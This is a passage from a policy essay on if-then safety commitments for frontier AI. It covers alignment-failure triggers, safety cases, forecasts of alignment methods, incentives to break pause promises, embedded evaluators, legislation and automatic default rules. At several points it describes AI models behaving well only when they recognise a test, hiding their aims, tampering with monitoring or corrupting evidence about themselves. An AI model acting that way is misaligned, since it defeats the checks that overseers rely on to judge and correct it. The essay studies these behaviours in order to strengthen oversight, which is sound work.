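| Ambiguous: 100 of 2,000 (5%) | Allowed | Restricted until the company has better evidence |
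| Clean: 20 of 2,000 (1%) | Allowed | Restricted until the company has made the rest of its case |

When there is a clear failure, the safety-case rule may be the more lenient one. A safety case can rest on inability (the model could not do the harm), control (the safeguards would stop it) or alignment (the model would not try). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses this division and endorses the approach of Balesni and colleagues, who cautiously assumed that the AI was misaligned and made no argument from alignment. A company with such a case could respond to the 160 failures by saying that it never relied on the model's good behaviour. That reply is fair if its controls really are that strong, but it means that no evidence about alignment, however bad, would change what the company did. A drafter who wants such evidence to matter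 should write that a clear failure restricts the model whatever the safety case contains.

When the result is ambiguous, the choice of rule determines the outcome. Ambiguous results would be common for models near the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 4.5 percent would fall in the ambiguous range, failing in 84 to 116 scenarios, about three times out of four. Under the safety-case rule, the company would probably ask for a second test. The commitment should fix the size of that test beforehand, because a company that can keep adding scenarios until it gets a passing result has a much better chance of passing by luck.

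After the clean result, the company has nothing more to show under the bad-evidence rule, but under the safety-case rule it still has to explain why a low rate of one kind of misconduct means that the overall risk is low. Safety engineers usually begin by listing the hazards and how each could lead to harm, then argue that the protections against each are sufficient. The credentials test would cover one item on that list. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which criticises how AI developers have used safety cases so far, adds that the argument should cover a system from development to its use after release. This is a lot to ask of a company whose model has just scored 1 percent, though it is easier to justify when the model can recognise tests.

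The main weakness of the safety-case rule is that someone has to decide whether the case succeeds, and a well-written argument may persuade people who cannot check the evidence. The EU's Code of Practice has the same default and a similar weakness, because developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

It seems best to use each rule where its errors would do the least harm. A wrongly permitted agent can do only limited damage if all it can do is edit a company's website, so a rule that restricts it only on bad evidence is enough. An agent that can alter training runs or monitoring could corrupt the evidence about itself and its successors, so the company should have to make a safety case for that access even after a clean result.

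### Committing to a prediction about the next model

The clauses so far concern a model that already exists. A company must also decide whether to build a more capable one, and all its alignment evidence will then come from older models. To test whether that evidence transfers, the company could predict how well an alignment method will work on the next model and agree beforehand what will depend on the prediction.

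Suppose the method is to train a model on conversations in which an assistant gives advice about ethical dilemmas, which worked well for Kutasov and colleagues. The company takes three existing models of increasing capability, trains a copy of each with the method and a copy without it, and gives both copies a reserved test. To compare the results, it can use a measure from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. If a model behaves well in a share *a* of cases without the training and in a larger share *a′* with it, the training has closed this much of the remaining gap:

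G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a).

A model that improves from 80 to 95 percent has closed three-quarters of the gap, so G = 0.75.

If G is 0.80, 0.77 and 0.73 for the three models, the company might predict 0.70 for the next one, with a range from 0.60 to 0.80. It publishes a fingerprint of the prediction before it trains that model. If the next model turns out to misbehave in 20 percent of scenarios without the method, it should misbehave in 4 to 8 percent with it. The commitment could then read:

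> If the rate is above the predicted range, the company may not use the method as evidence that the new model is safe, and may not give the model access to training code or monitoring. After two such failures in a row, it may not start training a more capable model until it has correctly predicted the method's effect on another model of the present size. If the rate is within the range, the company may use the method as evidence for this model, and also for the next if that model can complete tasks no more than twice as long. If the rate is below the range, the company gains no new permission until the reviewers understand why.

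The last condition covers results far better than expected because the model may have recognised the test. Even if it did not, the company has learned that it understood its own method less well than it thought. Bad behaviour also still counts when it was correctly predicted. A model with a rate of 6 percent would match the forecast and still meet trigger (b) if the scenarios were the ones from that test.

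The closest precedent is the simulation that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues fixed the predictions before they looked at the results, although the method included a change that OpenAI had made after releasing the model. They also registered three hypotheses. The data narrowly supported the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than OpenAI's usual difficult prompts (p = 0.047), and were consistent with the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003 percent of traffic. They did not support the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than simply repeating the previous model's rates (p = 0.66).

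No decision depended on these results, but if OpenAI had promised to restrict GPT-5.4 should the simulation fail to predict better than the old rates, it would have had to restrict the model. That would have been a poor reason for a restriction, because the old rates did well mainly where the two models behaved alike. The simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A commitment should therefore be based on the size of a prediction's error. It should also name the behaviours that matter most and treat each separately, since a good average can conceal a large error, such as the 21-fold error in predicting GPT-5.4's misuse of its browser tool.

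Predictions of how alignment training will affect a model are still weak. Chen and colleagues tried to forecast whether training a model on a given dataset would make it noticeably worse in some respect, such as deception or sycophancy. They built their forecasting system using 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones. Given one case where the problem appeared and one where it didn't, the system rated the first as riskier about 80 percent of the time. Leading models asked directly were right 48 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best system read the training data and did better than forecasters that could see how weaker models had turned out after the same training, which suggests that earlier results alone don't predict later ones well. The experiments used small datasets of about 1,000 examples and multiple-choice questions, so the results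 may not apply to the training of a leading model.

Liu and colleagues trained four open models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each model's support for other values changed. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the changes, with a correlation of 0.05. The best method, which compared the models' internal activity as they applied the values, reached 0.45, out of a possible 0.89 for a method of that type. The patterns of similarity were much the same in all four models (the average correlation was 0.84), which is an encouraging sign for transfer between models, since the four came from two families and ranged from about 7 to 32 billion parameters.

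With forecasts of this quality, a company should expect to be wrong often, and it would be unlikely to sign a commitment that halted its development after one missed forecast. The clause above therefore bars the company, after a first failure, only from relying on the method and giving the model sensitive access. Someone more worried about the next model could reply that developers shouldn't train it if they can't predict what their alignment methods will do. That position is reasonable, but it supports restricting development now, and a company that accepted it would not need the experiment.

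The company could also choose predictions that it was bound to get right. If a model almost never misbehaves on a test without the method, a correct prediction that it will almost never misbehave with the method is no evidence that the method works. The reviewers should therefore choose the test, and require that the copy not trained with the method misbehave in at least 10 percent of scenarios.

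Even a genuine success justifies only a small step beyond the models tested, because a method may work on four models in a row and fail on the fifth if that model is the first that can reliably hide its aims.

### What the clauses leave to judgement

The 5 percent limit is the least justified number in the draft. It would separate Claude Mythos 5 from its successor by a wide margin, which makes it convenient, but that does not show that 5 percent is safe. Stelling and colleagues recommend working in the other direction. A company should first state its risk tolerance, then use a model of the risk to show that its thresholds keep the risk within it. For this threat, a very simple model would be:

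serious incidents per year = N × r × m × s,

where N is the number of tasks, r is the rate of violations in real use, m is the share that monitors miss, and s is the chance that a missed violation does serious harm. With a million tasks, one violation in 10,000, monitors that miss 5 percent and a one-in-1,000 chance of serious harm, the result is 0.005, or one serious incident in 200 years. The company knows N and can estimate m from planted violations. The reserved test does not supply r, because its scenarios are much more tempting than ordinary work, and s is close to a guess. If the guess is too low by a factor of 100, the company should expect a serious incident every two years.

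The reviewers would also have to decide whether an agent with vague instructions had permission for what it did, whether the scenarios resemble real work, and whether the company's explanation of a failure is good enough to lift a restriction. No formula can settle these questions, but they are narrower than whether a model is dangerous, and the reviewers could practise on past incidents before the commitment took effect. If they published their reasons each time, the company and its critics would know how they were likely to treat the next case.

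## What would keep the parties to the commitment when the trigger is reached?

Even a well-drafted commitment can fail if the developer has more to gain by breaking it once the trigger is reached. Four devices might make developers keep their commitments: promises tied to what competitors do, evaluators who work inside the company, laws, and rules that take effect unless someone stops them. They differ in who can still change the terms after seeing the result, and in how well they work with evidence about alignment, which people can usually interpret in more than one way.

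### Why a developer may break a promise it meant to keep

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan can be the best option when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. To keep people from building there, a government announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is sensible. People can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

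A promise to pause can fail in the same way. The company benefits at once, because recruits, customers and officials trust it more. Suppose that trust is worth 1 to the company, it would lose 5 by pausing, and it sees a 10 percent chance of ever reaching the trigger. The expected loss is 0.5, so the promise is worth making. When the trigger is reached, the company has already had much of the benefit and would lose the full 5 by pausing. Unless it would lose at least as much by breaking its promise, it will be tempted to break it, even if it was sincere at the start.

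Competition adds to the temptation. In the table below, developers A and B have both promised to pause and have both reached the trigger. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both would rather pause together and get 3 each than race and get 1 each, so it made sense for both to promise. But A now does better by continuing, whether or not B pauses. If B pauses, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B continues, A gets 1 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 each.

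If a penalty for continuing were certain, any penalty above 1 would change both answers. If there were only a one-in-four chance that anyone would impose it, it would have to be more than 4. Ambiguous evidence lowers that chance because a company can deny that it reached the trigger. A commitment based on alignment evidence therefore needs either a heavier penalty than one based on a clear measurement or a better way of settling what the evidence shows.

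The table may overstate the value of racing ahead alone. If the developers think the danger is serious, it might be worth only 2 to each of them. A would then prefer to pause if B did. If q is the probability that B pauses, pausing gives A an average of 3q and continuing gives 2q + (1 − q), so A should pause when q is above one half. No penalty is needed in this version, but each developer needs good information about what the other will do.

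The people who judge the evidence may also be tempted to depart from the commitment. In *Robust Rules for Voluntary Disclosure*, Auster and Mass (2026) analyse a situation in which one party may have hard evidence that it can withhold but not fake, and another must decide what to do. In many earlier models of this kind, the decision-maker gained nothing by fixing its response in advance. Their decision-maker can't assign probabilities to what it doesn't know and wants the best guaranteed outcome. If it is unsure about the matter it is judging, it will be tempted to soften its standards after the other party stays silent, so committing beforehand is valuable. If it is unsure how much the other party knows, it will be tempted to react too harshly, and a fixed rule makes both parties better off.

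Their model isn't about AI, but a regulator would often be unsure how dangerous an AI system was and how much its developer had found out. That is a reason to settle in advance what happens when a developer produces no test result. The draft clauses did this by counting a missing result as a failure.

### Promises that depend on competitors

When Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, it added an appendix of commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them can require a delay, one when Anthropic is clearly ahead and the other when every competitor with a comparable model has strong protections. Under a third, which does not necessarily require a delay, Anthropic must make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if the safeguard is much better than its own and would cost it no more to adopt.

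The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in the case where pausing is hardest, when a competitor with weak or unknown safety measures is close behind. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but it does not promise to do so.

The required standard of evidence is also high. In the more hopeful version of the table, a developer should pause once it thinks its competitor is more likely than not to do the same. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" that all relevant competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained, so it could be fairly confident that they can and still have no obligation. This device works worst when the evidence needs the most interpretation. If the risk is misalignment, for example, Anthropic would have to judge whether other companies' models were aligned, with much less access to them than to its own.

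Anthropic can also change the terms. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. A new version may take effect on the day it is published. Between February and July 2026 the company issued five new versions, two of which changed the definition of the automated research threshold, on which both duties to delay depend. The reasons it gave were plausible, but it could use the same procedure the day after a bad evaluation result.

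Employees are one check on a company reinterpreting its triggers. Anthropic must show the complete text of each Risk Report to at least 200 of its employees and may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. An executive who wanted to reinterpret a trigger would have to do it in front of people who could object or resign.

In a public argument in November 2026 about whether a company should pause without waiting for others, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". On this view, safety-minded companies and countries should stop even if they expect everyone else to carry on, and employees of those companies should quit. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's case against it. His first choice, Plan A, is a global pause,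 but he thinks it will probably not happen. The fallback, Plan C, depends on the most careful companies being ahead when AI becomes dangerous. If they stop alone, they may give up that lead without getting a global pause.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described the fallback in more detail in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In this plan, the careful companies widen their lead, agree on a pause among themselves just before AI becomes superintelligent, and spend the time on alignment. They release the result at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin objected that anyone who believes they are the good side can use this reasoning to justify accelerating. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that a mutual pause is his first choice too, and a pause among the most safety-minded companies his second. He accepted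 that the companies might fail to agree on one.

Under Plan C, the companies would pause when AI reached the critical point, but nobody has written this if-then commitment down. The companies would have to agree that the point had been reached, and by then each would have invested even more in the race.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought that Alexander had attacked a weak version of unilateral pausing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a limited version in which one company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller research on capabilities too, and moves the staff to alignment and product work. The company resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and can adjust it later to fit what others do.

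Irving argues that a conditional promise, to pause if others do, is not necessarily easier to get than an unconditional pause, though many people assume it must be. A company that makes a conditional promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, which companies do not usually do. The pauses of 2026 fit this claim. OpenAI stopped training in September and Anthropic delayed a training run in November, and neither waited for a competitor.

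The first payoff table helps show why a time limit matters. Suppose its numbers cover ten months, and A pauses for one month, then resumes unless B has joined. If B ignores the pause, A gets 0.9 instead of the 1 it would have got by racing throughout. If B joins at the start, A gets 3. The pause is therefore worthwhile if A sees more than about a 5 percent chance that B will join. If the pause had no end date, that chance would have to be more than one in three. B also has a reason to join, because racing would earn it 4 for one month and 1 for the other nine, an average of 1.3, while joining would earn it 3. All this assumes that A can tell whether B has really stopped, and that B believes A will resume.

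Irving's proposal seems to be the better guide to what a company might do, but it fits poorly with a trigger based on alignment. If a company pauses because its model tampered with monitoring, and resumes because a competitor kept training, the model itself has not changed. The time limit makes the pause easier for a company to accept by replacing the exit condition. A drafter could instead let the company resume training after a month but keep the suspect model away from training code until the company had explained the fault.

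### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can reduce developers' uncertainty about what their competitors are doing, and can make it harder for a company to deny that it has reached a trigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

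This access matters more for alignment than for most capabilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk from a model used inside the company also depends on whether monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to alarms, and an outsider who can only chat with the finished model cannot see either.

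Anthropic began the arrangement in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The six-member METR team has company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

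Those two reports are compatible, but a redaction could have nearly the same effect as a veto. METR might be free to write that it disagreed with Anthropic about a model, but unable to publish the transcript that would persuade a reader. Some redactions are necessary, because details of a security weakness would help attackers. A fair rule would let evaluators state that a redaction had removed evidence important to their conclusion. Under its policy, Anthropic already asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment on redactions in this way.

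Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from the work. Anthropic's own rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude people who have a financial interest in the company and people who are related to, romantically involved with, or living with an employee, but they don't exclude employees' friends.

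The evaluators' limited authority is the most serious problem for an if-then commitment. A bank supervisor is backed by a regulator, while the embedded evaluators' announced role is to observe, assess and report. If METR concluded that a model had met a trigger and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its view, but the model could keep running. The reviewers in the draft clauses had more power, because their decision would itself start the restriction.

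Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That would help with the staff shortage, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has a financial interest in the technology being released.

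Even so, embedded evaluators are the best of the four devices for *interpreting* alignment evidence. They can read the logs, ask the engineers what happened, and find out whether a worrying result led to a repair or to a change in the test. Publication also discourages breaking a promise, because people outside are more likely to find out. But evaluators can't discourage it enough by themselves. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement by agreeing not to remove a team while a dispute about a trigger is open, and to let the team announce its removal at any time.

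### Law, and a small voluntary demonstration

A law could give an evaluator's finding the force it lacks now, and could apply to every competitor at once. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice do some of this, but leave most of the terms to the developer. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for US legislation, saying he was convinced that developers needed to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

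- Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- Testing: government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models for dangers that include loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
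- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company must admit them.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones: a company must wait before it uses a much more capable model for this work.
- Pacing: the law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block a model would do the most to hold developers to a commitment. In the payoff table, it removes the option of continuing while the other side pauses. It also covers training and internal use, unlike a rule about releases.

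Someone still has to decide what counts as unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but expects contested judgement calls to be unavoidable, given the state of the science. He would still rather have the government make them than trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. That seems right for alignment evidence, because a court or an agency can decide which side must prove its case, hear both sides, and give reasons that apply to the next company too, even if it cannot make an ambiguous transcript clear.

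Liability could also help. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. If a company published a trigger and then ignored it, plaintiffs might use the document against it in court. But liability would apply only after someone had been harmed, and it might encourage lawyers to keep the triggers vague.

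After a bad result, a law is harder to change than a company policy because a chief executive can't amend it alone. But legislators can repeal it, officials can interpret it leniently, and a government can decline to enforce it. A law may also never pass. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

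Anthropic presented some voluntary steps as demonstrating its principles. It delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Stanton quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. It also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on improving later models, according to the text quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

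These steps would probably delay dangerous capabilities only briefly. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the training delay will postpone them by a median of two to three days, although they think this figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so developers recover most of the lost progress. The table gives estimates for the waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for the law. All the estimates assume that developers keep to the rule as AI takes over more of the research.

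| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two for work on alignment. Häggström found the 14-day wait almost too inadequate for words. He optimistically assumed that six more generations of models remained before the critical point, in which case the waits would add up to 84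 days.

The training delay is even weaker evidence about commitment. It shows that a leading company can postpone a run when it chooses the timing, length and purpose. No trigger required the delay, so it does not show what Anthropic would do if a trigger required one at a worse time. Amodei addresses that question only in brackets. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". As with OpenAI's similar promise, the people who would have to stop decide whether the condition has been met.

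The waiting period is closer to a real rule, because it applies even if the company finds no fault in the model. Evaluators could use the time to study the model's alignment before the model works on its successors. But when the period ends, the company may use the model whatever the evaluators have found, unless an agency extends the wait or some other rule forbids it.

### Rules that take effect by default

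Under some other rules, the restriction takes effect unless someone acts to prevent it. Two such rules from outside AI have been used often enough, and under enough pressure, to show how this kind of rule can fail.

The first concerns American banks. During the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, hoping they would recover. Some took larger risks with government-insured deposits, and the crisis eventually cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a set of restrictions tied to a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses. As capital falls, the bank must stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets or less, the regulator generally has 90 days to close it or take it over. The regulator may choose another course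 only if it documents its reasons and the federal deposit insurer agrees.

The rule gave banks a reason to hold more capital and made it harder for regulators to keep waiting, but it did not prevent large losses after the 2008 financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2011 that every bank that failed after going through the process for lack of capital had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through the process. Capital is a late sign of trouble, because a bank can make bad loans for years before it has to record the losses. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when it collapsed in March 2023, because the measure left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds.

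People also interfered with the measurement while leaving the rule unchanged. In May 2008 an official at the Office of Thrift Supervision allowed IndyMac, a California lender, to count $18 million it had just received as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept the bank in the top category on paper and spared it restrictions on some of its deposits. IndyMac failed two months later.

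An automatic rule for AI would be vulnerable to both problems, especially if it depended on measuring alignment. Bank capital has an agreed definition, audited accounts and decades of data, while a measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the scenarios, the grader and how the model interprets the test. A developer with discretion over these could keep the measured rate below the limit without breaking any rule. Anyone who would suffer from the response should therefore have no control over the measurement, including a regulator who would be embarrassed by it.

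The second precedent handles disagreement better. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the UN Security Council wrote a "snapback" into the resolution that endorsed the deal. Any state still taking part could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions, which meant that Russia or China could not use a veto to protect Iran.

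The first attempt to use the snapback, in 2020, failed because of a dispute over who had the right to use it. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and almost all the other members of the Council said it was no longer a participant. The United States declared that the sanctions were back, and nearly everyone ignored the declaration.

Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. In September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a proposal to allow six more months also failed. The sanctions returned at the end of the month, as the resolution provided. Russia and China rejected them as invalid, so the rule could restore the legal obligation but could not ensure that everyone would enforce it.

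The three countries had also waited a long time. Iran had been exceeding the limits on enrichment since 2019, after the American withdrawal, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, when the deal allowed only 3.67 percent. The Europeans had reasons to hold back, because they hoped to rescue the deal and Iran argued that others had broken it first. They acted seven weeks before their right to do so expired. Most of the delay came before they decided to start the response, which was automatic only after that decision.

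A commitment about AI could borrow the voting rule and repair that weakness. Suppose an agent may work on training code for three months at a time, and its access then ends unless two of three reviewers vote to renew it. If the reviewers can't agree on what a strange transcript means, or the company withholds the logs, the access lapses. Nobody has to accuse the company of anything or prove that the model is misaligned. This rule suits alignment evidence well, because reviewers will most likely disagree about what the evidence shows.

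This arrangement would still depend on the reviewers, who might renew the access every time out of habit or for fear of losing their positions. It would also sometimes take a useful and harmless agent out of service, so it makes most sense for the few kinds of access that could do lasting damage. If the rule were only a company policy, the company could rewrite it just before the vote. Writing the default into law, or into a contract that the company could not amend without the reviewers' consent, would at least prevent that.

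## Is it better to commit in advance, decide later, or restrict now?

The best choice depends mainly on how likely a warning is to come before the danger, and on how well a restriction would work. A government or company that commits in advance may choose the wrong trigger. If it decides later, it may act too late. If it restricts AI now, it may give up valuable products and research to prevent a harm that would not have happened anyway.

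### Planning for possible findings

In 2024 California's politicians argued over SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Critics said there was little evidence of such dangers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) proposed a way to make progress without settling that dispute. Researchers and policymakers would write a "blueprint" that maps possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses.

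Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. Until a trigger is met, companies only have to make plans and test their models. This approach also saves time, because a legislature that started work after a model crossed a dangerous threshold might need another two years to pass a law.

The blueprint is weaker than a commitment, however, because it offers only *candidate* responses, so officials could consult it and then do something else. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence. If a trigger had to meet the same standard, the response might come after the harm, so a useful blueprint would have to specify which early and uncertain signs are enough to trigger a response.

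### The case for deciding later

A trigger written early may measure the wrong thing. Bommasani and colleagues complained that the EU and the United States had based legal thresholds on the computing power used in training, without solid evidence for the numbers. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for self-copying models also turned out too strict.

Transformer argued that the law should require companies to write commitments and keep them, but that it was too early for the law to set specific triggers, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them or what to do about them. That argument is now somewhat weaker for biological weapons, which developers have been testing for over several years. It is still strong for alignment. If a legislature had set a maximum blackmail rate in 2025, companies could have met it by training on similar scenarios, and later models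 might still have misbehaved in ways the law did not mention.

A bad rule can also be hard to remove. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that early governance choices can have long-lasting effects. But a decision to have no rule can last too, since companies will build their businesses around the absence of one.

Anthropic moved towards deciding later when it replaced its promise to pause with regular Risk Reports. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". But as Williams and Freund noted, flexibility gives assessors less reason to play down a risk.

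Some commitments can be made early with little loss. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. If safety research gets a constant share, setting that share before the safety technology is known is nearly as good as setting it afterwards, unless safety work also makes models more capable. This result is about how much to spend, not what should trigger a halt, so it suggests that a government could fix a safety budget now even if it chose the triggers later.

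### How a demand for evidence can delay action

People who want to decide later usually want better evidence first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting can keep that evidence from appearing, because AI companies control much of it and have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since the documents could help an opponent in court.

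The evidence is also biased towards risks that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth, and those successes had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. A good record is even less reassuring for an AI system that might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

Industries have exploited such uncertainty before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. These precedents show that calls for more research can go on for decades if nobody says what research would be enough. They don't show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating them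 all as one group.

An if-then commitment is supposed to state in advance which evaluation results will trigger which actions. Casper and colleagues doubted that the blueprint from Bommasani's group did this. They called its milestones, which included a taxonomy of risks and the blueprint itself, "unworkably vague", and noted that researchers had already published a large database of AI risks that seemed to satisfy the first. A blueprint with no thresholds or deadlines could keep people busy without ever obliging them to act.

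They proposed process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work, rather than a pause. They distinguish this from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on some use of a model, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because registering models, assessing their risks and reporting incidents all produce the missing evidence. If the threshold for a process rule is badly chosen, a few companies do some unnecessary paperwork.

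This answers the argument about bad triggers well, but only for rules that place a light burden on developers. California's SB 53 relies mainly on such rules, which don't specify when a developer must stop.

### Racing to the brink

Critics of if-then commitments have long objected that a conditional rule lets developers race to the point of danger and hope they can stop there. The rule doesn't limit their speed until the trigger is met, and each developer has a reason to go as fast as it can.

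Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project developed this objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). Westover argues against a strict conditional rule that would require a company to halt development if outside auditors don't find its case for a model's safety convincing. He compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes work more slowly than expected.

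To separate this problem from bad measurement, Westover imagines a magic box that is always right about whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A rule based on the box would still leave several dangers. Thieves could steal a model that the company had decided not to deploy, or the methods for making one. A pause might begin with little notice, leaving governments no time to negotiate with one another. Companies might avoid releasing or testing models in situations where the models could misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI could do.

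Westover expects a worse outcome without the box. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Development might then continue much as before, with the auditors' approval.

A well-drafted commitment can deal with part of this by including a buffer and by covering security and internal use as well as deployment. But a buffer measured in capability may last only weeks if AI starts to speed up its own development, and it doesn't help if the developer can't tell how close its model is to being dangerous.

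In August, the AI Futures Project also argued for slowing AI development later rather than sooner. Its *How to pace the US frontier* favoured a monthly limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, as the best system if someone could run it well. A fixed cap on research computing power gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time gained later is worth more, because the danger is greater by then and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. The group recognised that a poor version of the risk limit might displace rules that are harder to manipulate. Its two positions are compatible if one describes what a competent regulator should do and the other describes what to do without one.

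### Pausing as soon as possible

In August the AI Futures Project was confident that governments should slow development sharply once AI could fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to slow down sharply immediately, but all wanted a moderate trial. They worried that a plan to wait for the milestone might never be carried out, because the government could change its mind or models might already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agreed.

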